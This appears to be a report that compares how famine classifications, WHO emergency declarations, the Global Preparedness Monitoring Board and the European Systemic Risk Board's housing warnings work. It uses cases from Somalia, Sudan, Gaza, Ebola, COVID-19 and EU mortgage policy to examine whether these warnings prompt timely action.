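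No area crossed the famine thresholds in 2022 either, but the droughts killed tens of thousands of people. About nine in ten of those who died in the latest crisis were children under five.

Ouchtar and colleagues estimated these deaths from 496 household surveys. They reconstructed each district's population and fitted a model that predicts death rates from drought, malnutrition, measles and malaria, then subtracted the death rate in a period without drought. The 95% interval for the latest crisis is 28,200 to 125,100 deaths. Using a different drought-free period gives an estimate of 104,700 deaths, with an interval of 17,000 to 170,300. The surveys also seem to have missed crowded parts of southern and central Somalia, presumably because the survey teams couldn't reach them.

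Even so, both later crises probably killed far fewer people than the one in 2010–12, though the population had grown. The death estimate for 2010–12 comes from an earlier version of the same method, so the figures can be compared, but only roughly.

Milder conditions don't explain the difference in 2017. Watkins called that drought the worst in living memory, and according to ODI's *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia*, more than twice as many people lost their livelihoods or basic services as in 2011. But Somalia by then had a working, if fragile, state, according to *Famine in Somalia*, a 2017 commentary signed by Majid, Khalif and eight others. Some of the worst-hit areas had also received a lot of investment to help people withstand droughts.

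Donors and aid agencies remembered 2011 as well, and Maxwell and his co-authors think this partly explains the prompt response in 2017. A review for DFID, then Britain's aid department and a major donor that year, attributed the absence of famine partly to the speed and scale of aid, and also to remittances and Somalis' own efforts. It concluded that nobody could say for certain that aid had averted a famine.

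The warnings in 2011 were already good, so better warning can't account for much of the improvement. Donors changed how they reacted to warnings. The warnings were probably still necessary, since donors would have had little reason to pay so early without a forecast. If early aid explains even a quarter of the difference in deaths between 2010–12 and 2017–19, it saved more than 40,000 lives. A quarter is only a guess, but the fraction doesn't have to be large for early aid to have been worthwhile.

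### Waiting for the word "famine"

During the 2022 drought, many aid workers and journalists called for a famine declaration in Somalia because they believed it would release money. The Feinstein researchers tested this belief by looking at 16 findings in six countries from 2011 to 2022. The findings ranged from a declaration of famine to a statement that some households were in Phase 5. Funding rose after seven of them and fell after nine. Outside Somalia, it rose after only four of 12. No increase since 2011 has been close to that year's tenfold rise.

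They add that warnings seem to raise more money than declarations, but their data give this little support. Funding rose after three of the four findings of famine or likely famine, but after only three of the eight warnings that famine might come. One of the four findings, in Nigeria, concerned a famine that had happened months earlier. There are too few cases to draw firm conclusions from either pattern.

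Comparing funding in the months before and after a famine finding is also a crude test. Donors fix most of their budgets long before the money arrives, so a rise may have nothing to do with the finding. The finding may help even when funding falls, because aid agencies can move money within a country to the district that needs it most, as they did in South Sudan.

The better argument against waiting for a declaration, regardless of these numbers, is that one of the thresholds is a death rate. A donor who waits for a famine finding therefore waits until people are dying in large numbers. In a statement on Sudan, FEWS NET (2024) acknowledged that many people die while analysts gather and check the evidence.

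The Feinstein International Center team argues against solving this by lowering the thresholds, because every emergency would then count as a famine and the label would no longer help anyone decide where scarce money should go first. They would rather have donors respond to projections. This seems right, but donors would then have to accept that they will sometimes pay to respond to a famine that wasn't coming.

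There is also a dispute about whether the current thresholds are too strict. L. H. Lumey, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and co-authors argue that the IPC's mortality threshold, designed for rural Africa, works badly in middle-income cities (*Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine*, 2026). If 0.5 people per 10,000 normally die each day in a poor rural district, deaths there must quadruple to reach the threshold of 2. In a healthier city with a normal rate of 0.2, they must rise tenfold. Lumey and co-authors also want analysts to look for sharp increases within particular age groups, which an overall death rate can hide.

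Missing data has the same effect. Famine is most likely where armies keep out aid workers, and they keep out survey teams too. The committee can't confirm a famine without evidence, so it will tend to miss famines in the least accessible places, though we can't tell from this how many it misses. Its strictness also makes it harder for a government to dismiss a finding by saying that the committee calls everything a famine.

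### Sudan since August 2024

On 1 August 2024 the committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp near El Fasher that then sheltered more than 400,000 displaced people. It was the committee's first famine finding in over seven years and the third since the IPC began two decades earlier, according to the World Food Programme (2024). The committee limited its conclusion to Zamzam because it had little data from elsewhere, but warned that other areas might also be in famine.

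Sudan's army-led government denied there was a famine, and in December 2024 it suspended its participation in the IPC. UN agencies have to seek the government's consent to deliver aid, as WDEZ explained at the time of the finding, so its view mattered even though its enemy, the RSF, controlled most of Darfur.

The government did make one important concession when it reopened the Adre crossing from Chad, a main route into Darfur that it had closed for six months. The first food trucks crossed again on 21 August, less than three weeks after the finding (Pan-African News Wire's *19.5 Million Sudanese Face Acute Food Insecurity as Famine Risk Grows* (2026)). The timing suggests that the finding helped, though pressure over the closure could also have led to the decision. Reopening the crossing didn't end the hunger in Zamzam before the RSF overran the camp the following April.

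The IPC later confirmed that famine had spread to El Fasher and to Kadugli, a city in South Kordofan. In February 2026 it issued an alert about two more areas of North Darfur, Um Baru and Kernoi, where many people had fled after the fall of El Fasher. In Um Baru, 52.9% of young children were acutely malnourished, far above the 30% threshold. But the IPC stressed that the alert wasn't a famine classification, according to UN News' *Child Malnutrition Hits Catastrophic Levels in Parts of Sudan* (2026).

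In May 2026 the IPC found no area of Sudan in famine, though it put 135,000 people in Phase 5 and named 14 areas at risk. The finding may reflect a real improvement in some places, or a lack of surveys. In October the committee said it had too little data for a full analysis, even though surveys in two camps in South Darfur had found high death rates and malnutrition above the famine threshold. It still called the situation a humanitarian catastrophe "of historic proportions" (UN News' *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine*).

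Donors responded to Sudan on a much smaller scale than they had to Somalia in 2022. The UN asked for about $2.9 billion for Sudan in 2026. It had received a fifth of this by April, according to Anews' *Sudan famine risk persists as 19.5M face acute hunger* (2026), and less than half by 8 October. Aid groups had planned to reach 4.8 million people a month from February to May, but in February they reached about 3.1 million.

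The funding shortage left many households on half rations, but more money would not have removed every obstacle to aid. Gunmen fired on two trucks carrying WFP food in early October, killing at least one person. In late November, Radio Dabanga's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* described a report from the Somoud Alliance, a Sudanese civilian coalition, that listed visa restrictions, looting and the bombing of aid supplies among the obstacles.

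### The interruption of FEWS NET

In early 2025 the US government's freeze on foreign aid took FEWS NET offline. The network had supplied one of the two sets of analysis behind the Zamzam finding, and its messages to USAID, the largest donor, had helped bring money to Somalia before the worst of the 2022 drought.

FEWS NET later came back online, as Devex reported, and in July 2026 it was again warning of famine in Darfur and South Kordofan (Radio Dabanga's *Famine Risk in Sudan Could Worsen Until January*). No published study estimates the harm caused by the gap in warnings, which would be hard to separate from the effect of the accompanying aid cuts. In Sudan, the cuts probably did more harm than the loss of the warnings. USAID, the agency FEWS NET used to warn, no longer funds the country's community kitchens. It had provided nearly 44% of Sudan's aid in 2024, and about 80% of the kitchens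 closed when its money stopped, according to Zeteo's *Famine Conditions Spread in Sudan Amid World's Worst Hunger Crisis*.

### Gaza since August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. More than half a million people in the Gaza Strip faced catastrophic conditions, and the IPC expected famine to spread to two more governorates by the end of September. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) based its finding on "reasonable evidence," a standard that requires clear evidence for two of the three famine thresholds. It wrote that the famine was entirely man-made and that "the time for debate and hesitation has passed."

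Israel rejected the finding. It admitted a food shortage but denied having a policy of starvation. The day before the announcement, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had approved a plan to occupy Gaza City. The plan was expected to displace more than 800,000 people, according to Axios' *Famine in Gaza confirmed by hunger monitor for first time* (2025). Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire that October, which reduced the fighting but didn't end it.

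In December, after the ceasefire, the IPC said there was no longer famine in Gaza. By mid-2026 it put all five governorates in Phase 3, and child malnutrition had fallen to a level it classes as acceptable. It attributed the improvement to reduced fighting and the larger amounts of aid that Israel was letting in (The Korea Times' *Despite improved food security in Gaza, gains remain fragile* (2026)).

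The ceasefire explains the improvement much more directly than the IPC's famine finding does. Israel had also begun to relax its almost total blockade in mid-May 2025, three months before the finding. The finding may have added to the pressure for a ceasefire, but there's no good evidence that it did.

The IPC projected that famine would spread to the two other governorates by the end of September, but it never did, and a sceptic could take this as a sign that the IPC exaggerates. The ceasefire doesn't fully explain this, because it began after September. However, the IPC's next analysis covered only 16 October to 30 November, when more food was already arriving, so it doesn't show how bad conditions were in September.

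Israel still disputes the IPC's work. COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza, called the July 2026 analysis biased and said it ignored Israeli data on aid entering Gaza. Israel claimed that more than 1.8 million tons of food had entered since October 2025 (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements*). That would be roughly 3 kilograms per day for each of 2.1 million people, far more than a person typically eats.

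If the tonnage is right, it is strong evidence against any claim that Gaza lacked food in 2026, but only weak evidence against the claim that people were hungry. In the July analysis, 83% of households said they had no source of income (Donmez (2026), in *1.4M people in Gaza expected to face 'high levels of acute food*). Families without an income can go hungry even when markets are full, which is why the IPC surveys households as well as looking at supplies.

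In its July analysis, the IPC also warned that without food aid, about 1.9 million people, or 90% of the population, would face acute hunger by the end of the year. Aid had been falling since February, partly for lack of money.

Funding ran short anyway, and from early October the WFP cut the number of people it fed in Gaza from 1.6 million to 1.1 million. Its director for Palestine, Shaun Hughes, blamed a lack of funding, not access (National Herald, *Funding crisis forces World Food Programme to cut food aid to Gaza*). COGAT said it was letting in as much as aid groups and traders wanted to bring. A WFP spokesperson told Yohanan that within weeks some families were back to one meal a day (*Aid group*, The Times of Israel).

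By mid-November about 1.4 million people in Gaza faced acute hunger, floods had destroyed some families' food stocks, and the WFP was handing out hot meals only every other day. It was $436 million short for the next six months, according to ABC Color's *La falta de fondos y el invierno amenazan con agravar la crisis* (2026). In a joint statement with the UN's migration agency, the WFP now blamed continued access restrictions as well as the funding shortage (World Food Programme's *Winter Hits Gaza Hard as Food and Shelter Aid Runs Short*).

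## Pandemic alarms: the World Health Organization and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has one formal alarm for epidemics, the "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). WHO can declare a PHEIC over a handful of cases if it expects the disease to spread, whereas analysts usually can't classify a famine until people are already dying at a set rate. WHO declared its first PHEIC in April 2009, over H1N1 swine flu, according to *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*. Since then it has declared PHEICs over polio, Zika, COVID-19, mpox and Ebola.

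### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. They set no numerical threshold. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the amendments to the treaty that took effect in September 2025.

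The affected country must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event might qualify as an emergency. If the Director-General, WHO's elected head, thinks it does, he consults the government. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must consult an Emergency Committee before deciding. According to PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, he chooses the committee's experts for each event, and they elect their own chair and write a short report after each meeting. The committee only advises. In July 2022 most members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway.

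He then issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he extends them. The regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and ASIL Insights (2024), from the American Society of International Law, agrees that they bind no state. So states must tell WHO about dangerous outbreaks but don't have to follow its recommendations. Under a weak form of "act or explain", a state that goes well beyond the advice, for example by refusing entry to travellers, must send WHO its reasons, though nobody punishes it if it doesn't.

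The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025. The amendments do not let WHO order global lockdowns, although the US health department (HHS) claimed they would in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). They do create a committee of states to help carry out the regulations, but Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies* describes this committee as "non-punitive".

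### The "pandemic emergency"

The amendments also created a second alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must first find that there is a PHEIC and that a communicable disease is causing it. Four more conditions must then hold:

1. The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
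3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

A pandemic emergency is the highest level of alarm, above an ordinary public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Because "high risk" is enough to meet the first three criteria, WHO doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill up. Think Global Health connects the new level to the slow response to COVID-19, when the International Health Regulations didn't define a pandemic.

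In January 2020, WHO's own experts wanted an intermediate alert for outbreaks that were worrying but might not yet qualify as a PHEIC. Governments instead added a level above the PHEIC, which doesn't help a committee that can't decide whether to declare a PHEIC.

The new level also adds few legal consequences so far, because nearly every rule for a pandemic emergency also applies to any other PHEIC. This could change under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in 2025. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. But the details depend on an annex that governments were still negotiating in July 2026, according to WHO (2026).

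### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic, a small boy in Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. Laboratories didn't identify the virus until March 2014. Médecins Sans Frontières, whose doctors were treating patients, called the epidemic unprecedented at the end of March and out of control in June. WHO's committee first met on 6 August, and Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, about twenty weeks after laboratories identified the virus.

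The largest single response came in mid-September, about six weeks after the declaration, when the United States committed $750 million and planned to send 3,000 military personnel. Between the declaration and that commitment, total cases rose from about 1,100 to more than 6,500, and deaths from under 1,000 to about 3,000, according to *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*. It concludes that a declaration has little value without money and staff ready to follow it.

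The declaration may have helped to bring the money, but governments had other reasons to pay attention by then. In late July, a traveller carried the virus to Lagos, Africa's largest city, and two American aid workers caught it in Liberia. *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* notes that most foreign staff and funding arrived only after August and September, when cases were multiplying and the danger to the rest of the world had become clearer. Governments could also act without a declaration, as China did when it sent some aid in April.

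The promised help was also slow to arrive. A third of the $2.9 billion donors pledged hadn't reached Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of 2014, according to a news summary in a global health journal (*NEWS* (2015)). The United States eventually set up 15 treatment units with 1,700 beds. These could have saved many more lives in August 2014, but many of the units opened after the epidemic in Liberia had begun to decline. The New York Times found in 2015 that the 11 units built by the US military had treated only 28 Ebola patients in total.

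### COVID-19, January to March 2020

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Its Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January, when China had fewer than 600 confirmed cases, and split about evenly on whether to declare an emergency. Several members objected that the rules allowed no intermediate level of alert. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited, although he could have declared an emergency without the committee's agreement.

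The committee met again on 30 January and this time supported a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. China then had more than 7,700 confirmed cases, and 18 other countries had fewer than 100 between them. WHO told all countries to prepare to find cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its member states' request, investigated what happened next. Its chairs were Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia. The panel argued in its 2021 report that WHO could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting. It criticized governments more harshly because most of them waited to see what would happen, and it called February 2020 a lost month.

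The committee's hesitation caused a delay of about a week, and many governments then took roughly another six weeks to act forcefully. If infections in a country double every five days, a one-week delay multiplies them by about 2.6, and a six-week delay by more than 300. Most countries didn't have steady growth as early as January, so the governments' delay usually did less harm than this, but still much more than the committee's.

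South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam were among the countries that acted early. They had received the same warning as Italy and the United States, so the warning can't explain why they responded better. All three had dealt with SARS or MERS, earlier coronavirus diseases, and their officials had seen what happens when a government reacts too slowly. Donors to Somalia similarly responded faster in 2017, probably in part because they remembered the 2011 famine.

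Many governments acted only in mid-March, after Tedros first called COVID-19 a pandemic on the 11th. The word had no legal meaning at the time, unlike WHO's January emergency declaration. But Italy had locked down the whole country two days before the speech, and pictures of its overcrowded hospitals probably frightened other governments more than the word did. Using the word in January might therefore not have made them act sooner.

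### Travel bans against WHO's advice

When WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency, it advised against restricting travel and trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and many other countries imposed similar restrictions. In February 2020, governments often imposed border restrictions that WHO had advised against, while doing less within their own countries than it recommended.

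During the West African Ebola epidemic, more than 50 countries also imposed stricter travel measures than WHO had recommended, according to Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare's *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2017).

A declaration can therefore change what governments do without making them follow the accompanying advice. A travel ban appeals to governments because, unlike training contact tracers, it is quick, visible to voters, and puts much of the burden on foreigners.

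Ignoring the advice isn't always a mistake, though. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and kept deaths very low for the next two years. WHO wrote in its 2026 Ebola declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, that border closures and travel restrictions "have no basis in science". This is too strong as a general rule, but more reasonable for Ebola, which spreads mainly through direct contact with people who already have symptoms. WHO also warned that closures push people towards informal crossings where nobody checks them, and make it harder to get staff and supplies to the outbreak.

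### The price of reporting an outbreak

Travel bans also do harm by punishing countries for reporting. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the government promptly told WHO. Within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The country's foreign ministry complained that other governments were punishing South Africa for being good at genetic sequencing.

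An invented example shows why a government might choose not to report an outbreak. A health minister learns of an unusual cluster of pneumonia that has a 10% chance of becoming an epidemic. Reporting it will cost the country $500 million in lost trade and tourism. If an epidemic does follow, an early report will save the country $2 billion and the rest of the world $20 billion. The expected saving is $2.2 billion worldwide but only $200 million at home, so a minister who considers only the national interest will keep quiet. Other countries could make reporting worthwhile by promising more than $300 million in compensation, or by not imposing trade and travel bans.

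The regulations address this partly by keeping reports confidential. WHO generally can't share what a government has reported with other states until it declares an emergency, confirms that the disease has spread internationally, or finds that local control is likely to fail. Confidentiality makes it safer for a government to report, but it keeps everyone else uninformed during the weeks when preparation would help most. The Independent Panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. Under the amended rules, WHO must still consult the affected state first.

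Governments can't always hide an outbreak, because WHO can use reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them. That government must then send a first reply within 24 hours. A minister who expects the news to leak anyway has less reason to hide it.

The same fear affects WHO itself. In 2015 the Associated Press obtained internal emails showing that WHO officials had discussed declaring an Ebola emergency in early June 2014, two months before Chan declared one. One senior official worried that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act and stop cooperating. When Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, the committee advised against a declaration three times. After the third meeting, its acting chair said there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might restrict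 travel and trade. Tedros declared an emergency a month later.

The committee's concern about the likely reaction was reasonable. But if WHO holds back an alarm whenever it expects an overreaction, governments can't tell whether its silence means that the outbreak is minor or that it is serious and WHO fears the response. The regulations contribute to this confusion by requiring the Director-General to consider "the risk of interference with international traffic", which he could read as a reason for or against declaring an emergency.

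### What a declaration brings

Declarations matter most to poorer countries. Rich governments can mostly pay for their own response, whereas low- and middle-income countries often need foreign grants, loans, staff and supplies, as *A systematic examination of international funding flows* points out. No declaration obliges anyone to provide this help. *Building systems for preparedness*, a review of research on public health agencies, found several studies in which donor money rose during emergencies and fell afterwards. This pattern doesn't isolate the effect of a declaration, because the outbreak also attracts donors.

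Vaccine reached Congo much sooner after WHO's second mpox declaration than after its first. After the first, in July 2022, rich countries vaccinated people at risk, but Congo, where the disease had circulated for decades, went another two years without a significant supply. WHO declared the second emergency in August 2024, a day after Africa's public health agency had declared a continental one, and the first large delivery of vaccine reached Congo about three weeks later. The timing suggests that the declarations helped, although a new strain was also spreading quickly and alarming donors. The mpox response remained short of money, and *From PHEIC to PHECs*, an article on the African system, reports a gap of about $220 million as foreign aid fell.

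### The Ebola emergency of 2026

On 17 May 2026, two days after Congo announced an Ebola outbreak, Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over Ebola in Congo and Uganda. He said in a briefing that no Director-General had ever declared a PHEIC before convening a committee (WHO (2026)). He could do so because both governments had been consulted and he judged the need urgent. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

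At the time of the declaration, Ituri province in eastern Congo had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had two confirmed cases. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola that had no approved vaccine or treatment. The declaration came far more quickly than in 2014, but the virus had been spreading for some time before anyone identified it.

Some responses came within days. Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people. WHO raised its emergency funding to $3.9 million. *Day Zero* (2026), published by IPPS, the secretariat of the "100 Days Mission", announced that the declaration had also begun the countdown for that mission, an international effort to develop vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of a new threat. By mid-November, 182 days after the declaration, researchers were still evaluating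 candidate vaccines and treatments.

Uganda soon had the virus under control, with no new cases between 16 July and the committee's second meeting in August (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). But the virus kept spreading in Congo, which had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, and imported cases had reached Kenya and Nigeria, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Infections and deaths rose about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*.

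This is strong evidence that a fast declaration isn't enough, though the epidemic might have been even worse with a slow one. The response did grow considerably, and after six months Congo had more than two dozen laboratories able to test for the virus, up from two, and nearly 2,000 treatment beds. The joint statement in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) says that health teams had brought most of the early centres of infection under control. But armed conflict kept them out of other places, and two-thirds of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres. Some health workers had reportedly gone unpaid since August, and strikes followed. A donor or a finance ministry could have fixed the pay problem without a scientific breakthrough.

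Tedros kept the emergency in force on 18 November. Later that month the agency updated its recommendations and called for better security and faster research (WHO (2026)).

### The Monitoring Board's slow warning

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel, warned governments about future outbreaks, whereas a PHEIC concerns one that has already begun. WHO and the World Bank set up the Board in 2018, after the West African epidemic showed how badly prepared the world was (The Brussels Times, *World still remains ill-prepared for pandemic, experts warn*).

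The Board's first annual report, *A World at Risk*, came out in September 2019. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The Board asked heads of government to commit money to preparedness and build stronger health systems. It also asked donors to increase funding for the poorest countries, and the UN to rehearse its response to a deadly respiratory pathogen. Many of the report's targets had a deadline of September 2020.

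The Board published its report about fifteen weeks before the first news from Wuhan. No government could have rebuilt its health system in that time, so it would be unfair to judge the Board by how ready the world was in early 2020. But reviews of the Ebola epidemic had made similar recommendations years earlier, and the Board itself complained of a cycle in which governments panic during an outbreak and neglect preparedness once it ends.

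Funding figures give some idea of how governments responded over a longer period. *Follow the money* counted more than $165 billion in international financing for preparedness and related capacity between 2016 and 2022. Investment in most areas, such as surveillance and emergency operations, stayed fairly stable. Immunisation was the exception, rising from 15% of the total in 2021 to 40% in 2022 because of COVID-19 vaccination. The figures therefore show no sign of a jump after the Board's warning, and the clearest change came from the pandemic itself. They exclude countries' domestic spending, which could have followed a different pattern.

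COVID-19 led to new laws and institutions, including the amended regulations, the Pandemic Agreement and a World Bank fund for preparedness. Emergency health funding rose only for a while, however, and development aid for health has since fallen back to 2009 levels, according to Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*, which describes the Board's May 2026 report. The report also found that mpox vaccines took 24 to 27 months to reach poorer countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, and that WHO had detected nearly twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015. That increase could mean outbreaks are becoming more common, but better surveillance would also raise the number.

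Governments can easily put off responding to a warning about a threat that isn't immediate. A health minister who pays for laboratories this year gives up something voters want now, and the benefit may come under a successor, or never become visible because the outbreak stays small. An Emergency Committee at least forces a decision about a named disease on a particular day. No specific event triggered the Board's warnings, and nobody who received them had to reply.

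In its 2026 report, one of its last before its mandate ends this year, the Board asked governments to set up a permanent, independent body to monitor pandemic risk, to finish the Pandemic Agreement, and to secure money for preparedness and the first days of a response (Hindustan Times' *Frequent infectious disease outbreaks becoming more damaging*). The request for a permanent monitor is reasonable because governments are poor judges of their own readiness, even if an expiring body might be expected to recommend a permanent successor.

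In October the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). The July draft (United Nations, 2026, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure*) acknowledged that the world was "still insufficiently prepared", much as the Board had told governments seven years earlier.

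## The European Systemic Risk Board: warnings with and without a duty to reply

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can demand an answer from governments, which the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board could not. The ESRB looks for dangers to the whole financial system, such as a housing boom built on risky loans. A banking crisis differs from a famine, but like the other early-warning bodies, the ESRB warns governments about rare and very large losses and can't force them to act.

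The Board can also issue either a "warning", which requires no reply, or a "recommendation", which obliges the recipient to act or explain why it hasn't. This makes the Board unusually useful for comparing the two approaches. If recommendations work better, that would be relevant to newer bodies such as the EU's scientific panel on AI.

### How the Board issues and follows up a warning

*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) created the Board and sets its procedure. The Board's governing body has 37 voting seats. National authorities, almost always central banks, hold 27 of them, one for each EU country. The rest belong to the European Central Bank, the European Commission, the EU's three financial supervisors, and the heads of the Board's advisory committees. The president of the European Central Bank is the chair. Nobody with a post in a national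 government may be a member.

The ESRB can adopt a warning by simple majority, but it needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation or to publish either one. Recipients usually see the text well before the public does. The Dutch finance minister received the *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019) with a confidential letter dated 10 July, about eleven weeks before publication.

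By a set deadline, the recipient of each recommendation must tell the Board, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done, and justify anything it hasn't done. In practice the recipient fills in a form, as the Dutch central bank did in October 2021 (De Nederlandsche Bank, 2021).

A small team of assessors then grades the reply. The content of the measures counts for three-quarters of the grade, and proportionality and reporting count for an eighth each. A country that did nothing can still be graded "sufficiently explained" if the assessors accept its reasons. Assessors don't grade their own authorities, but they do grade colleagues, because the committee that appoints them consists mostly of officials from central banks and supervisors. If the Board finds the reasons inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Parliament and the Council, but it can't impose a fine.

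The Board's warnings and recommendations are less different than they sound. The Board follows up on both, and Dierick, in an article for Belgium's Financial Forum, mentions published responses to the 2016 warnings. A minister who ignores a warning can also expect a recommendation later.

### Three rounds of housing warnings

The Board's longest series of warnings concerns mortgages. In a housing crash, banks lose money on unpaid loans, and indebted households cut their spending, which can deepen a recession. The Board has mainly asked for two remedies.

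One is to limit how much people can borrow, for example by capping the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of a mortgage relative to the price of the home. A buyer who borrows the full price owes more than the home is worth as soon as prices fall, while one who borrows 80% does so only if prices fall by more than a fifth.

The other remedy is to make banks hold more capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times. With a 2% buffer, a bank needs another €2 of capital for every €100 of lending, after adjusting for how risky the loans are.

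In September 2016 the Board warned Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In June 2019 it sent recommendations to all of these countries except Austria and the United Kingdom, and warned the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway for the first time. In December 2021 it sent recommendations to Austria and Germany, and warned Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein and Slovakia. The Board announced this last round in February 2022 (ESRB 2022).

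Of the 13 countries that the Board warned in 2016 and 2019, eight later received a recommendation because the Board thought they had done too little. By the Board's own standard, a warning alone was usually not enough. Among the exceptions was the Czech Republic, which adopted a legal framework for limits on borrowers after its 2019 warning, according to the Board's recommendation to Germany (ESRB 2022).

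The table shows what the eight countries did after receiving ESRB recommendations. The grades come from the ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023) and *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024). Euronews (2022) and EU Reporter (2022) add details on Germany and Austria.

| Country | Warning, then recommendation | New limits on borrowers | New capital requirements | Grade |
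|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2016, 2019 | Non-binding, January 2020 | Not in the recommendation | Largely compliant |
| Denmark | 2016, 2019 | None | Buffer of 2% from December 2022, 2.5% from March 2023 | Partially compliant |
| Finland | 2016, 2019 | Non-binding, January 2023 | Not in the recommendation | Fully compliant |
| Luxembourg | 2016, 2019 | Binding, January 2021 | Not in the recommendation | Fully compliant |
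| Netherlands | 2016, 2019 | None | Stricter mortgage rules for banks from January 2022, buffer of 1% from May 2023 | Largely compliant |
| Sweden | 2016, 2019 | None | Buffer of 2% from June 2023 | Fully compliant |
| Austria | 2016, 2021 | Binding, 2022 | None, buffer stayed at 0% | Fully compliant |
| Germany | 2019, 2021 | None | Buffer of 0.75%, plus 2% for mortgages, announced by February 2022 | Fully compliant |

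Countries were much more willing to restrict banks than home buyers. Four of the five countries that the Board asked to raise bank capital requirements did so, but only two of the eight introduced new binding limits on borrowers. The reason is probably political. FM Magazine's *ECB confronts housing bubble with limited tools* calls mortgage caps "deeply unpopular", whereas few voters have a view on capital buffers. Different institutions also made the two decisions in Germany and the Netherlands, where the financial supervisor or the central bank raised the capital requirements and elected politicians rejected the tighter mortgage limits.

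The duty to reply was the same for both kinds of measure, so it can't explain why a country accepted one and refused the other.

### What "fully compliant" means

Germany received the top grade in 2024 without adopting the loan-to-value limit the Board had asked for. Christian Lindner, then finance minister, had rejected the limit in a letter to the Board, saying banks would be expected to act "prudently" instead. According to the ESRB's *Implementation standards for country-specific recommendations* (2024), full compliance on this item required a legally binding limit. The assessors marked Germany's inaction as "sufficiently explained", which didn't lower its overall grade. They were assessing conditions as of June 2023, when higher interest rates had cooled housing markets across Europe and a new limit was harder to justify.

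Finland's grade rose from partially to fully compliant after it adopted a non-binding limit on loan repayments relative to income. The Board had also wanted a binding limit, but the assessors gave that item no weight because Finnish law didn't allow one. Finland therefore received the top grade without changing the law to allow a binding limit.

The Netherlands went from partially to largely compliant without changing its position on mortgage limits. The Board had asked it to reduce its loan-to-value limit, which was 100%, but the governing coalition had agreed not to because a lower limit would make it harder for first-time buyers to get a home. The assessors found this response insufficient, and the Dutch representatives didn't dispute their conclusions on financial stability. The grade rose because the final round also counted tax and housing reforms, on which the Netherlands scored well.

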